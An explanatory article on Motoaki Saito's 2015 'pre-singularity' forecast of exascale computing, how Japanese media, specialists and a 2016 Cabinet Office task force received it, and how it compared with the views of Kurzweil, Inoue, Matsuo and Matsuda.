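# How Japan received Motoaki Saito's pre-singularity forecast

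## What Saito forecast, and how it differed from Kurzweil's singularity

Motoaki Saito, born in 1968, is a Japanese entrepreneur who builds supercomputers. He founded the chip designer PEZY Computing in 2010 and later set up sister companies for memory and cooling. In January 2015 he published a book forecasting that the next generation of supercomputers would transform society by about 2030, a change he called the pre-singularity (*zen-tokuiten*). The book appeared during Japan's third AI boom, which followed advances in neural networks in the 2010s.

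The term "pre-singularity" builds on "technological singularity", the point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made that idea famous with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, and he dates the event to 2045. Saito's pre-singularity, which he also called the "social singularity", comes earlier and concerns society: how people get energy and food, whether they have to work, and how long they stay young.

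The forecast also uses the word "exascale," which describes a supercomputer's speed. Engineers measure that speed in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. An exascale machine performs at least a billion billion operations per second, or one exaflops. Japan's K computer ran at about 10 petaflops, a hundredth of that. *To exascale and beyond* (2019), an article from RIKEN, the research institute that developed K's successor, describes the newer machine as about a hundred times faster than K.

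### A book about supercomputers

Saito's *Ekusasukeru no shogeki* (2015), or "The Impact of Exascale", is a 587-page book from the Japanese publisher PHP Institute. According to the publisher's summary, exascale computing will bring free energy, a society in which nobody needs to work, and people who do not age. In January 2017 PHP published a shortened, 254-page version as Saito's *The Pre-Singularity* (2017). The 2015 subtitle mentioned only supercomputers, while the new one put artificial intelligence first and described a social singularity as close. Saito used that phrase again in November 2017, in the subtitle of *Will Artificial Intelligence Bring Capitalism to an End?* (2017), which he wrote with the economist Tomohiro Inoue.

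AI was a much smaller part of Saito's thinking at the start. A month after the book came out, he gave a talk to computing specialists, *Peta/Exa/Zetta/Yotta … PetaFLOPS and beyond* (2015), in which he listed the uses he had in mind for his processors. He named fusion research, drug discovery, protein analysis, weather and earthquake prediction, and medical imaging. AI shares a heading with cloud computing, and the only entry under it is "various". This fits his background, as he came to the subject of social transformation as a hardware designer. Before PEZY, he and a co-founder had designed eleven large processors at companies that made medical systems, and had seen those companies cut chip development first whenever profits fell.

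The most detailed list of what the pre-singularity would change is second-hand. It comes from *What Is the Singularity?*, an explainer by the editors of IoTBiz, a site belonging to the telecoms company DXHUB. *What Is the Singularity?* credits the concept to Saito, dates the pre-singularity to about 2030, and distinguishes it from the singularity by its focus on human society rather than AI. In this account, energy would become free, the world's food problem would disappear, and some arrangement would prevent war. Notes and coins would go out of use, and governments would hand out a basic income or the necessities themselves, so that people could live without working and spend the time as they liked. Nanobots smaller than bacteria would look after health from inside the body, ageing would stop and even reverse, and daily life would move largely into virtual reality.

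The items on energy, work and ageing match the publisher's summary of the book, so they can safely be attributed to Saito. The rest are less certain, because IoTBiz presents the list as changes that people currently expect and does not quote him.

Saito partly explained how a faster computer would do this in slides for a March 2017 symposium talk, *Research Ventures Aiming to Achieve the Pre-Singularity and Singularity with Japan's Own Technology* (2017). He wrote that an exascale machine could hold a model of an entire fusion reactor, and engineers could run detailed simulations of it over and over. In biology, researchers who had worked through genes could go on to proteins and then to metabolism. He said it matters that a faster machine can finish a hundred-year calculation in one year, but also that it can attempt a calculation a hundred times more complex, noting that a mouse brain running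 a hundred times faster would be no more intelligent.

Computing could plausibly lead to better reactor designs and better medicine, but the path from there to a society without work is much longer. Cheap power has to make food and goods cheap, and then someone has to decide that everyone gets a share. In the IoTBiz list, that decision falls to governments, and a supercomputer has no bearing on whether a parliament votes for a basic income.

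In the same slides, Saito listed five grand challenges for supercomputers, which he credited to China's thirteenth five-year plan: energy, food, military and national security, medicine and life science, and pollution and natural disasters. Beside them he wrote of creating the pre-singularity or social singularity.

### The loop of hypothesis and simulation

In 2016 Saito added a mechanism that he said he had not imagined when he wrote the book. He explained it in an interview with Kentaro Watanabe, which survives as a reposted transcript. There is little reason to doubt the transcript, since its main figures match the slides Saito showed the following March.

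Saito described what AI could already do as extracting features, or patterns, from data. Programs had beaten people at shogi and Go and had diagnosed illnesses that doctors had not recognised, but he regarded this as barely a start. He argued that an AI engine a thousand times faster could extract patterns from an enormous range of natural and social events, and that comparing those patterns and looking at them as a whole would inevitably reveal new regularities. Finding such a regularity in effect means proposing a hypothesis.

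The next step is to test the hypothesis, which Saito saw as the bottleneck. His example was gravitational waves, ripples in space that physicists had predicted a century before an instrument was sensitive enough to detect them, in September 2015. More advanced hypotheses need larger and more precise apparatus, which takes money, people and time. An AI that produced huge numbers of hypotheses would make the problem far worse, since most of them would be wrong. Saito said that perhaps one in a hundred would pass testing, or one in ten thousand. Nobody could build a giant experiment for each, and he doubted that people would even understand most of what the AI proposed.

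Saito said an exascale machine would remove the bottleneck by reproducing the experimental apparatus in a virtual physical space, with greater precision than in the real one. The AI engine would propose hypotheses and the supercomputer would test them. Most would fail or be revised before the next round. He expected that, after enough rounds, this loop would confirm theories far beyond human reach, eventually including a unified field theory, a single account of the four forces of nature.

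By March 2017 Saito had added a third part to the loop, a quantum neural network, which uses quantum effects to solve combinatorial optimisation problems (finding the best option among a vast number of combinations). His diagram of what he called the strongest new foundation for science and technology places it between an AI engine a thousand times faster, which drafts the hypotheses, and a next-generation supercomputer a thousand times faster, which verifies them. The diagram gives no baseline for either "thousand", but his companies were building petaflops supercomputers at the time, and a thousand times one petaflops is one exaflops.

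The weak point in Saito's argument is the testing. A simulation works out what follows from the laws programmed into it, so it cannot establish that nature obeys a law nobody has confirmed. Saito's own example of gravitational waves shows the problem. Physicists had simulated the waves from Einstein's equations for years before 2015, but they still needed a detector to find out whether the waves existed. A unified field theory would face the same difficulty, and so would any hypothesis new enough to be really interesting. Simulation is very useful where scientists know the laws but struggle with the complexity, as with hot plasma in a reactor or the behaviour of a protein. The loop is therefore more convincing as a way to speed up engineering and applied biology, which are the fields that matter most for energy and health.

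### Dates that kept moving forward

In the interview, Watanabe asked Saito about the book's timetable, which was an exascale machine by 2020 and the pre-singularity about ten years later. Saito replied that this was already a little out of date.

| Event | Earlier date | Saito's date in 2016 | Moved forward by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exascale machine | 2020 (the book) | 2018 | 2 years |
| Pre-singularity | about 2030 (the book) | possibly 2025 | about 5 years |
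| Singularity | 2045 (Kurzweil) | 2030 | 15 years |

The changes further down the table are larger but less well supported. For exascale in 2018, Saito could cite competition from China, which he said was about to start up three different systems in 2019 and 2020. He also planned to finish his thousandfold AI engine in 2018 so that the loop could begin in 2019.

Saito gave two slightly different dates for the pre-singularity. He said the step from exascale would probably take less than five years, which would put it in 2023 at the latest. A little later he named 2025 as a real possibility, provided that understanding spread both among the public and from the top of government down. He may have added the two years to give society time to catch up. He placed the singularity in 2030, five years after the pre-singularity, without a separate argument for that date.

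Even the hardware date was very ambitious. Saito's June 2016 talk, *The Present State and Future Plans of the Ever-Evolving Immersion-Cooled Supercomputer "Shoubu"*, described the supercomputer his companies had installed at RIKEN. Its power supplies had been shutting down during large calculations, and the whole system could not complete one. After a year of work and the replacement of nearly all its parts, Shoubu had just passed one petaflops for the first time. Reaching exascale in 2018 would take a thousandfold increase in roughly two years.

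Saito could point to his engineers' record. They had developed the Shoubu design in four months, and in July 2015 their machines took the top three places on the Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by energy efficiency. In March 2017 Saito still thought 100 petaflops was technically possible that year and more than one exaflops during 2018, while the official Japanese schedule set 2022 for the successor to K. But in March 2019 RIKEN still described the exascale era as coming in the early 2020s.

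### What Saito took from Kurzweil and what he added

In *The Technological Singularity*, the physicist Takuya Matsuda (2012) gave Japanese readers a short account of Kurzweil's argument. Kurzweil starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every year or two, and extends it to many other technologies. Under what he calls the law of accelerating returns, technologies improve exponentially because each advance speeds up the next. He predicts that biotechnology will overcome most diseases by the middle of the century, nanotechnology will produce robots the size of molecules, and AI will improve alongside them.

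Like Kurzweil, Saito forecast accelerating progress, but he attributed most of it to supercomputers and did not assume that they would improve automatically. In the June 2016 talk he said that growth in supercomputer performance was slowing. In the 2017 slides he took the end of Moore's law as given and proposed to re-accelerate progress with small, liquid-cooled machines. Kurzweil expects his trend to continue whoever does the work, whereas Saito's forecast depends on particular people building a particular computer. This makes Saito's forecast easier to check, since people can see whether an exaflops machine is running by a given date. He did keep one piece of Kurzweil's reasoning almost intact. He wrote that supercomputers were becoming so complex that engineers would need the next generation to design the one after it.

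Saito's main addition to Kurzweil's forecast is a stage before the singularity. Matsuda (2014), in *The Year 2045, When Computers Will Surpass Humankind*, reported one of Kurzweil's earlier milestones, AI that becomes conscious around 2029, but this concerns machines rather than how people will earn a living. Kurzweil's six epochs also leave no obvious room for a social turning point. As the computer scientist Hiroshi Maruyama listed them in *A Society with Superintelligence* (2025), they are the formation of the universe, life, brains, technology, the fusion of technology with the brain, and the awakening of the universe. The singularity is the fifth, directly after technology. Saito put a period between the two that readers in their forties could expect to live through, and described it in terms of electricity, food and jobs.

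His 2016 revision made that period harder to distinguish from what follows it. The magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan ran a special feature on the singularity in January 2015, the same month as Saito's book. Its *Editor's Introduction* (Tsukamoto, 2015) argued that the dramatic part comes after computers overtake people, when machine intelligence begins to advance science itself and difficult problems are solved within a few years. Saito's loop is very nearly the same. If machines are already confirming theories that no human could construct, then by Tsukamoto's definition the singularity has more or less arrived, and "pre-singularity" names its early years. The two ideas were easier to distinguish in the 2015 version, where the supercomputer was a tool for human scientists and engineers.

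Kurzweil expected people to keep up with machines by merging with them, an idea Saito emphasized less. In Kurzweil's future, as Matsuda described it, nanobots connect the brain to outside computers, and by the middle of the century human intelligence with this support is more than a trillion times that of all humanity today. The resulting superhumans go on to rule the universe. In Saito's loop, the AI engine and the supercomputer do the science without being connected to human brains, and people receive the results, often without being able to follow the reasoning. People end up better fed, healthier and free of work, but far behind the machines. The IoTBiz list of pre-singularity changes does include nanobots, but only to monitor a person's health.

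Kurzweil's story, as Matsuda tells it, is about the human species, but Saito wanted Japan to reach the pre-singularity and the singularity first. Both are to come from Japanese technology, according to the title of his March 2017 talk. His slides show the Chinese list of grand challenges, then a count by country of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. In June 2015 the United States had 233 of them, Japan 40 and China 37. By November 2016 China and the United States had 171 each and Japan had 27. Saito predicted that by June 2017 China would have more than the United States, Europe and Japan put together. In response, he aimed for the world's first working exaflops machine.

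That aim was also a business plan. In June 2016 Saito described his group's processors, stacked memory and liquid cooling as technology that could be reused for AI engines and general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks people do. The same month he started another company, Deep Insights, to build the AI engine. Two of the three parts in his diagram were therefore products that his own companies were developing, and he needed investors and officials to believe his dates. This does not make the forecast wrong, and his work gave him a knowledge of the hardware that few other futurists had.

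## How media, technologists and government took up the forecast, 2015 to 2017

Saito's forecast reached the public as Japan's third AI boom was growing. The first two had come in the 1950s and the 1980s. The third grew out of deep learning, in which many-layered neural networks learn which features of the data matter. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's DeepMind, beat a leading South Korean professional by four games to one. That November Yutaka Matsuo (2016), an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, described the match to a business audience in a lecture called *The Accelerating Evolution of AI and Its Impact on Industry and Society*. Since 2015 he had also held a post at a new AI centre in AIST, a national institute for industrial technology. Kiyoshi Kurihara (2024), a science ministry official, lists the founding of an AI centre at RIKEN and of a government AI strategy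 council under his 2015 post in *The Government's New Supercomputer Strategy*. The term "singularity" spread with the boom. A Japan Singularity Association existed by August 2017, when the social theorist Shumpei Kumon (2017) wrote in *Human Civilisation and Artificial Intelligence I* that more and more people believed the singularity was coming.

In that climate Saito easily found an audience. Most of the surviving evidence from these years shows only that people paid attention to him. Evidence that they endorsed his forecast is much rarer, and any claim that he influenced their plans has to rest on matching phrases in documents that do not name him.

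### Why people listened to a chip designer

Saito's standing came from the Green500, which ranks supercomputers by energy efficiency. In November 2014 Suiren, a machine his companies had built for the physics laboratory KEK, came second with 4.95 gigaflops (billion operations per second) per watt, behind a German machine with 5.27. In the summer of 2015 PEZY-based machines took the top three places, led by RIKEN's Shoubu with 7.03.

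Shoubu's efficiency of 7.03 gigaflops per watt is relevant to the first step of the forecast, exascale computing, because electricity is one of the main obstacles to it. At that efficiency, an exaflops machine would draw about 142 megawatts, the output of a small power station. Saito's tiny company had raised the efficiency of its machines by more than 40 percent in under a year, so his views on what hardware might soon do deserved consideration. But the Green500 does not measure how large a problem a machine can solve or how reliably it runs, and Shoubu earned its score almost a year before the whole system could finish a large calculation. An efficiency ranking is also not evidence for his predictions of free energy, the end of work or the end of ageing.

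The lead was also hard to keep. Of Saito's machines, only Shoubu remained near the top in November 2015, still in first place. Saito explained in a June 2016 talk that a surge of Chinese entries had left two of his other machines too slow to qualify, and that a third had missed the deadline by three days. In November 2016, American and Swiss machines held the top two places.

None of this hurt Saito's reputation much. Kumon called him the Japanese IT entrepreneur most worth watching, and Kumon's account of his career explains some of the appeal. Saito had trained as a radiologist and made his name in Silicon Valley with medical imaging systems. According to Kumon, he came home after the 2011 earthquake to found PEZY, although the company dates from January 2010, and then outdid competitors around the world with a staff of about twenty. Saito also argued that state projects had grown too big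 to keep up with Moore's law, but that small private machines could. Japan had recently built the K computer as a large state project, so his argument made PEZY look like an alternative national strategy.

### What he told the specialists

The supercomputing community heard very little about the singularity. In February 2015, Saito spoke at a workshop on PC clusters in Osaka. His slides cover processors, cooling tanks and benchmark scores, but do not mention the pre-singularity. The only book he recommended was a history of the Skunk Works, the small Lockheed team behind the stealth fighter.

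He told this audience frankly what had gone wrong. His team had put blade servers designed for air cooling into the liquid, had run out of time to optimise the benchmark code, and had misjudged the power supply on the circuit boards. He also thanked Junichiro Makino of RIKEN, who had given him the benchmark code from an earlier supercomputer, and Kei Hiraki's laboratory at the University of Tokyo, which had helped to measure the electricity consumption for the Green500 entry. Established researchers do not usually spend time on a newcomer's machine unless they think it has value, so their help was an endorsement of the hardware, though not of the forecast.

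The RIKEN symposium of June 2016 was about two computers, Shoubu and a larger system called HOKUSAI. Saito spent nearly all his time on repairs, measurements and the specifications of the next model. He mentioned general-purpose AI once, in parentheses on the slide introducing his companies. Other researchers were due to report the same day on a simulation of the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement, which they had run on 1,024 of Shoubu's processors. Their work did not depend on any view about 2030.

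In March 2017 the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a state body that funds research, held a symposium on technology for the age of AI and connected devices. Saito gave a talk there with both the pre-singularity and the singularity in its title. His slides introduce the idea alongside the five grand challenges and return to it in the closing diagram of the hypothesis loop. The slides in between cover cooling tanks, memory chips and a processor roadmap running to a 5-nanometre design for 2020.

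JST had its own reasons for inviting him, as one of its programmes had developed a wireless magnetic link between stacked chips that Saito's group was bringing to market for the first time. He also mentioned that five of his six liquid-cooled supercomputers were on loan to national research institutes. Borrowing a machine shows less confidence in it than buying one, though the borrower still has to provide floor space, electricity and staff.

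In all three cases, the slides show what Saito chose to tell his audience but not how they responded. The slides suggest that he adapted his talks to his listeners, speaking more about society the further they were from building supercomputers. The invitations are evidence of attention, mostly to his machines.

### Interviews, and one serious reader

General readers got the forecast largely in Saito's own words. The Japanese edition of *Wired* published a conversation with him in 2016. The IT entrepreneur Ryo Shimizu included another in a popular book on AI that year, alongside interviews with leading researchers, and Kentaro Watanabe also interviewed him during this period. PHP published a shorter edition of Saito's book in January 2017, which suggests that it expected more readers.

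Interviews let people explain their views but seldom challenge them. In Shimizu's book, for example, Saito could say that humanity had so much evolution ahead of it that a mere singularity was no reason to panic. The interviews show that editors thought Saito would interest their readers, but it remains unclear how newspaper reviewers judged the 2015 book.

Kumon, a professor at Tama University who had spent years on a theory of how modern civilisation develops, assessed Saito in a 2017 study for NIRA, a private policy think tank. His sources on Saito were the book, the *Wired* conversation and a talk Saito had given to a study group. He gave the pre-singularity its own heading, after four accounts by prominent English-language authors of how machines are changing work: Brian Arthur's, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's, Tyler Cowen's and Martin Ford's.

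Kumon relayed the claims without much comment, including a pun that summed them up: "no work" and "no ageing" are both pronounced *furō* in Japanese. He also reported that Saito now counted 2016 as the first year of the pre-singularity because AI had improved so fast. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 date Saito had given Watanabe. Saito imagined every household with a small fusion reactor and a plant factory, and Kumon suggested in a footnote adding a 3D printer.

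Kumon concluded from the five accounts that a new kind of industrialisation had begun, one that would make human labour unnecessary and so require some guarantee of income. He thereby endorsed part of Saito's forecast, accepting its direction for work but not vouching for its dates or for the end of ageing. Saito may also have influenced him, although the other four accounts would have led him to much the same conclusion. Ford in particular had already argued that automation called for a basic income, and his argument did not depend on a supercomputer.

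Kumon and Saito disagreed sharply about general-purpose AI. Kumon thought it would very probably lead to human extinction and wanted a worldwide agreement to ban its development, while Saito was offering hardware to build it. Kumon recognized, however, that Saito was not a simple optimist, and quoted his warning that humanity might vanish before the singularity if it handled the pre-singularity badly or too late.

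Kumon was more sceptical of Saito's newest idea, a six-stage theory of evolution built on the connectome, the complete map of connections in a nervous system. The stages ran from simple creatures through human beings to connectomes on the scale of the Earth, the galaxy, the universe and something larger still. Kumon called this an even more intense optimism than before, and observed that at such a scale a theory of civilisation like his own loses its meaning. He discussed it alongside Kurzweil's cosmic epochs in a supplement, which he ended by calling these pictures of a superintelligent civilisation far too unrealistic. He took Saito's ideas about the economy of the next few decades more seriously, and kept the pre-singularity in the main text.

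### The government's task force on 2030

Saito's most prominent invitation came from the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister on economic policy. In autumn 2016 Shinzo Abe's government was aiming for a 600-trillion-yen economy by about 2020, and private-sector members of its Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy wanted someone to look ten years further ahead. The Cabinet Office's *On Convening the Task Force on the Outlook for 2030 and Reform* (2016) projects that by 2030 the baby boomers will be over eighty, much of the country's infrastructure will be old, and digital technology will be reshaping the economy. The task force was to describe a desirable 2030 and work backwards to the reforms needed in 2016.

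The Cabinet Office listed eleven members of the panel, four of them from the Council itself. The seven outsiders included a specialist in social security, an analyst of food and resources, the mayor of Iida, and Saito, the only computer maker. Another was Noriko Arai, a mathematician at the National Institute of Informatics who was known for her scepticism about AI. Officials probably weren't seeking a panel of believers, since they chose Arai, but Saito's appointment shows that they considered his view worth hearing.

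Saito gave the first talk at the first of the task force's six meetings, on 3 October 2016. The annex to the Cabinet Office's *Report of the Task Force on the Outlook for 2030 and Reform* (2017) lists it under a title about the coming pre-singularity and singularity, with a subtitle calling for a rethink of every "premise" in the face of approaching change. Saito was presenting his forecast directly to people who advised the prime minister. It was unusually relevant to their work because he had by then moved his predicted date for the singularity to 2030, the year they had to describe.

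Arai spoke on 27 October, in a session on education and work, about what people would need to learn once AI could pass university entrance exams. The Cabinet Office's record of the third meeting (2016) shows that Saito attended, so each had at least one chance to hear the other's side.

The task force presented its report on 25 January 2017. The singularity appears only in the annex, in the title of Saito's talk, and the members described a 2030 almost the opposite of his. They expected Japan to have 9.35 million fewer people of working age than in 2015, and wanted more people to work, and to work for longer. They wanted old people to stay active for life and hoped for about five more years of healthy life, whereas Saito expected ageing to stop. On automation, they cited an estimate that Japan would lose 1.61 million jobs by 2030 if it adapted and 7.35 million, still a minority of the workforce,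 if it did not.

Still, Saito's ideas probably left traces. The clearest is a footnote to a passage on how AI and robots will affect industry and jobs. In it, the task force noted that some expect AI and next-generation supercomputers to cut marginal costs drastically in the more distant future and open frontiers nobody can yet imagine. A marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, so this is Saito's prediction of free energy and free goods in economic terms. He is the most likely source, because his is the only talk in the annex with a title about supercomputing. But the footnote is slight evidence of his influence, since the task force reported the view without endorsing it and moved the change from the 2020s to an unspecified later time.

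In the main text, the members also repeated a warning that Japan had fallen behind China in research spending, AI and supercomputing. They cited the two countries' shares of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in 2016, which were 33.6 percent for China and 5.8 percent for Japan (the Japanese figure is dated 2006, evidently a misprint). Those shares match the June 2016 counts that Saito later showed at JST, but the ranking is public, so the figures may not have come from him.

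Two recommendations are more suggestive of Saito's influence. One was to place supercomputers in regional centres for universities, companies and government to share. The other, listed among concrete projects, was to install small supercomputers as part of new regional hubs for innovation. Saito's companies made small supercomputers, and no other member did. He may well have influenced policy advice here, but as a manufacturer with a product to sell, and a reader could support the proposal while thinking the pre-singularity absurd.

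Arai's main theme seems to have fared better than Saito's idea about society, which appeared only in a footnote. The members recommended that every school in the country concentrate on reading comprehension based on a deep understanding of meaning, an ability that would distinguish people from AI. A footnote explains that deep learning and other statistical methods struggle to connect sentences to what they mean. The report names neither Arai nor Saito at these points, although it credits another member, the social security specialist Kohei Komamura, with a proposal to raise the age at which people count as elderly.

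Saito's influence on the report was less visible in summaries and news coverage of it. The Cabinet Office's summary (2017) lists competition over AI and robots first among global changes, and gives estimates that AI and robots could replace 35 percent of the British workforce and 47 percent of the American. The Cabinet Office official Shinya Kodera (2017) mentioned supercomputers once when he presented the findings in *The Economy and Society to Aim for in 2030*, as a field where Japan was said to trail China. The Japan Times (2017) led with the call for more chief executives in their thirties and forties, followed by support for people with dementia and self-driving technology to prevent accidents involving elderly people.

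## What Inoue, Matsuo and other Japanese voices argued in the same years

Saito was one of several people telling the Japanese public what AI would do over the next few decades. On 29 September 2015, three of them spoke at a "singularity summit" that the Japanese edition of *Wired* held in Tokyo with the economy ministry: Saito, the AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo, and Takuya Matsuda, the physicist who had explained Kurzweil to Japanese readers. Saito spoke directly after a session with Matsuo. Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), a report in the online magazine of the advertising company Dentsu, puts the audience at more than 600.

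Saito told this audience that microprocessors had improved a trillionfold between 1971 and 2011, and at that pace would reach 1,126 trillion times the 1971 level by 2021. Doubling once a year gives the same figures after forty and fifty years, so they illustrate the law of accelerating returns but are not evidence for it. He added that a nation's power would come to equal that of its supercomputers.

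Yuji Ichisugi of AIST, another speaker, promised almost as much as Saito without an exascale machine. He was designing software modelled on the cerebral cortex, and expected human-like AI to make labour infinitely productive and humanity infinitely prosperous. According to Dentsu-ho, he said this would require people to share the wealth properly and overcome the limits on resources. The free energy Saito predicted would help with resources. The economist Tomohiro Inoue was more concerned with how to share the wealth.

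Inoue and Matsuda both gave dates, so their forecasts are the easiest to compare with Saito's.

| | Saito | Inoue | Matsuda |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives the change | Exascale computing, later joined to an AI engine | General-purpose AI, and robots that run on it | A general-purpose algorithm modelled on the cerebral cortex |
| When | About 2030, later possibly 2025 | From about 2030 | By 2045 |
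| Work and money | Nobody needs to work, and energy is free | Most jobs go, and a basic income supports people | Many people have no economic role |
| What could go wrong | Humanity responds badly or too late | Poverty and too little demand | The rich become far more intelligent than everyone else |

### Inoue's two models of growth

Inoue studied computer science and worked for an IT company before he became a macroeconomist at Komazawa University. In 2016 he published a popular book on AI and the future of the economy. Inoue (2026), in *Work in the Future Society of 2050*, summarised the book's forecast: general-purpose AI around 2030, explosive growth, serious unemployment, and possibly a deep deflationary slump unless the government paid a basic income.

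His case for explosive growth compares two economies. In the "mechanised economy", which has existed since the Industrial Revolution, workers and machines produce goods together, and people invest part of the output in more machines. Inoue's slides for a 2018 talk to the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence use a standard formula for this, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = A × Kᵅ × L¹⁻ᵅ

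Y is output, K is capital (the machines), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much machines matter relative to workers. Doubling both inputs doubles output, so if two machines and five workers make three cars, four machines and ten workers make six. If only the machines double and α is one third, output rises from three cars to only about 3.8, because the same five workers have to run twice as many machines.

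That limit holds growth down. New machines are made from part of the economy's output, so the stock of machines can grow quickly only while each machine produces a lot. Better technology raises output per machine, but adding machines to a fixed workforce lowers it. Eventually the two effects balance, and the economy grows roughly as fast as technology improves. Inoue puts that rate at about 2 percent a year. In a September 2018 lecture to a land ministry study group, he noted that American growth had been close to that for twenty years. He attributed the much faster growth of China and India to catching up.

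In the "pure mechanised economy", AI and robots do all the direct production. People still do research, manage and plan products, but labour drops out of the formula, leaving Y = A × K. Each machine now yields A however many others there are, so adding machines no longer lowers the yield. Inoue's 2026 slides give the resulting growth rate:

Growth rate = s × A₀ × eᵍᵗ − δ + g

Here s is the share of output that people invest, A₀ is the starting level of technology, g is its constant rate of improvement, δ is the share of machines that wear out each year, and t is time in years. The term eᵍᵗ keeps rising, so the growth rate does too. Suppose, for illustration, that people invest 20 percent of output, A₀ is 0.3, 5 percent of machines wear out each year and technology improves by 2 percent a year. The economy then grows by 3 percent at the start, about 6 percent after twenty years and about 10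 percent after forty.

In Inoue's model, technology improves no faster in the second economy than in the first, whereas Saito expected his loop of hypothesis and simulation to speed up science itself. Inoue's second economy grows explosively even though people continue to do research at a steady pace, because machines can build more machines without waiting for more workers. His forecast could come true even if Saito's loop failed.

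However, the formula includes only machines and technology. If factories also need energy, land or metals that machines cannot supply at will, the scarce input limits growth as labour did before. Human managers could also limit growth if each can oversee only so many robots. Saito's household fusion reactors would remove the energy limit, so his forecast addresses a constraint that Inoue's leaves out.

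Koichi Takahashi, a RIKEN researcher who had founded a study group on AI and society with Inoue in 2015, was closer to Saito on science. Hitachi's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution from the Viewpoint of the "Economics of AI"* (2016) describes a business event in August 2016 where he and Inoue spoke. Takahashi proposed "AI-driven science", in which AI would advance research by repeatedly generating and testing hypotheses, a process very similar to Saito's loop. But Takahashi, who had used the K computer to model cells, said that work on hardware and software alone would not reach the singularity. Researchers would also have to learn how living things process information. He did not name Saito in this account, but his objection applies directly to Saito's plan, which was built around two faster machines.

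### Jobs, basic income and the book with Saito

Inoue expected general-purpose AI to come from whole-brain architecture, in which engineers write programs that imitate the parts of the brain and then join them. He thought a full copy of the brain's network was about a century away. By 2018 he was fairly cautious about general-purpose AI too. He told the land ministry group that AI might understand the meaning of words around 2025 and that general-purpose AI might follow, but that many researchers doubted it. He also said that no statistics yet showed AI raising Japan's overall productivity, and he expected the effect to become visible around 2030, or 2025 at the earliest. Saito had named 2025 as a possible date for the pre-singularity and thought society might already be transformed that year.

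Inoue accepted that earlier machines had not raised unemployment in the long run, which he attributed to people changing jobs, but he thought general-purpose AI might take the new jobs too. In *Will AI Unemployment Become Serious?*, Inoue (2025) explained that AI differs from the steam engine because a steam engine never comes to behave like a person, however much it improves. According to the title of an article he wrote for a business weekly in October 2015, only a tenth of the population would be able to work in thirty years.

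He thought it more useful to ask how many people an occupation would still employ than whether it would disappear. An online shop, for example, creates work for the engineers who maintain it but takes work from shop assistants elsewhere. Until about 2030, he expected too many office workers and too few drivers and carers, because automating physical work requires robot hands as well as software. Creative work, management and hospitality would last longest. But most people who do creative work earn little from it, so a country of artists would have many poor people and only a few rich ones.

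Inoue therefore proposed a basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of earnings. At 70,000 yen a month, it would cost about 100 trillion yen a year. After cutting child allowances, unemployment insurance and other spending, the government would still need about 64 trillion yen, which he said it could raise by, for example, increasing income tax rates by 25 percentage points. He thought the real question was whether the rich would accept higher taxes. He argued that they had a reason to, since a business with automated factories still needs customers who have money.

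This was the background to the book on AI and the end of capitalism that Saito and Inoue published together in November 2017. Judging by what each had said separately, they agreed that machines would take over most work and that people would need an income that did not depend on a job. But Saito started from abundance, arguing that nobody has to work once energy and goods are nearly free. Inoue argued that people lose their wages first and share in the abundance only if the government redistributes it. He told the AI society that AI brings dystopia without a basic income and utopia with one.

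Inoue's order of events is more convincing than Saito's. A company can replace its staff as soon as that saves money, but prices may take decades to fall close to zero, and people have to get by in the meantime. Saito offered little for that period. Inoue at least had a policy and an estimate of its cost, though the size of the tax rise would probably make it hard to pass.

### Matsuo and machines that can see

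Matsuo expected AI to change industry by learning to see. At the *Wired* summit he pointed out that computers had overtaken people at recognising images that year. Microsoft had reported an error rate of 4.9 percent in February and Google 4.8 percent in March, against 5.1 percent for humans. He argued that robots had been clumsy because they could not recognise their situation. Now that they could, they would learn physical skills by trial and error, as a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, had begun to do in May.

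He therefore distinguished "adult AI" from "child AI". Adult AI processes large amounts of data in ways people have programmed, and is used mostly in sales, marketing and advertising. Google and Amazon have the data, so Japan would struggle to catch up. Child AI recognises things and improves its movements, which even small children do easily but which had been very hard for computers. He thought it would suit manufacturing, construction, farming and food processing, where Japanese companies had a chance.

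Saito and Matsuo both wanted Japan to catch up with American companies. Saito would have spent money on a machine a thousand times faster, while Matsuo would have spent it on getting factories and farms to adopt a technique that already worked. Matsuo's plan did not depend on an exascale computer arriving by a certain year. The two men spoke one after the other, but Dentsu-ho records no exchange between them.

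Matsuo was also much more reserved about the singularity. In his popular 2015 book on whether AI would surpass humans, he called the idea of AI conquering humanity a fantasy for the time being. He argued that a human being is intelligence plus life. Evolution gave living things the drive to survive and reproduce, and building intelligence does not by itself create that drive. This is a good answer to stories in which machines start to hate people, but it is weaker against an AI that pursues a badly chosen goal a person gave it, because that AI could do great harm without any survival instinct.

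### Matsuda and AI without consciousness

Of these figures, Matsuda was the closest to Kurzweil and the most openly enthusiastic about Saito. His 2013 book on the "2045 problem" introduced many Japanese readers to the singularity, and from 2015 he ran a discussion series called the Singularity Salon. It is unclear whether Saito spoke there. At the *Wired* summit, Matsuda had high hopes that Saito's supercomputers would give Japan the hardware to overtake its rivals. This is a clearer endorsement than anything in the government's documents, but Matsuda was praising the hardware, and he thought general-purpose AI also required working out the master algorithm of the cerebral cortex.

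Inoue, Saito and colleagues (2017) discussed what the singularity would mean for Japanese companies in *What is the world's new common sense, "Singularity"? (Part 1)*, a panel discussion that Dentsu published in December 2017. This Saito is Kazunori Saito, who co-led a network of Japanese graduates of Singularity University in California, not Motoaki Saito, the supercomputer builder.

Matsuda separated two questions that people often confuse: whether an AI can do many tasks or only a few, and whether it is conscious. He argued that a general-purpose AI without consciousness would be enough to bring about the singularity, although people fear a conscious machine like the one in the *Terminator* films. Motoaki Saito's loop fits this argument well, since neither the AI engine nor the supercomputer needs to be conscious.

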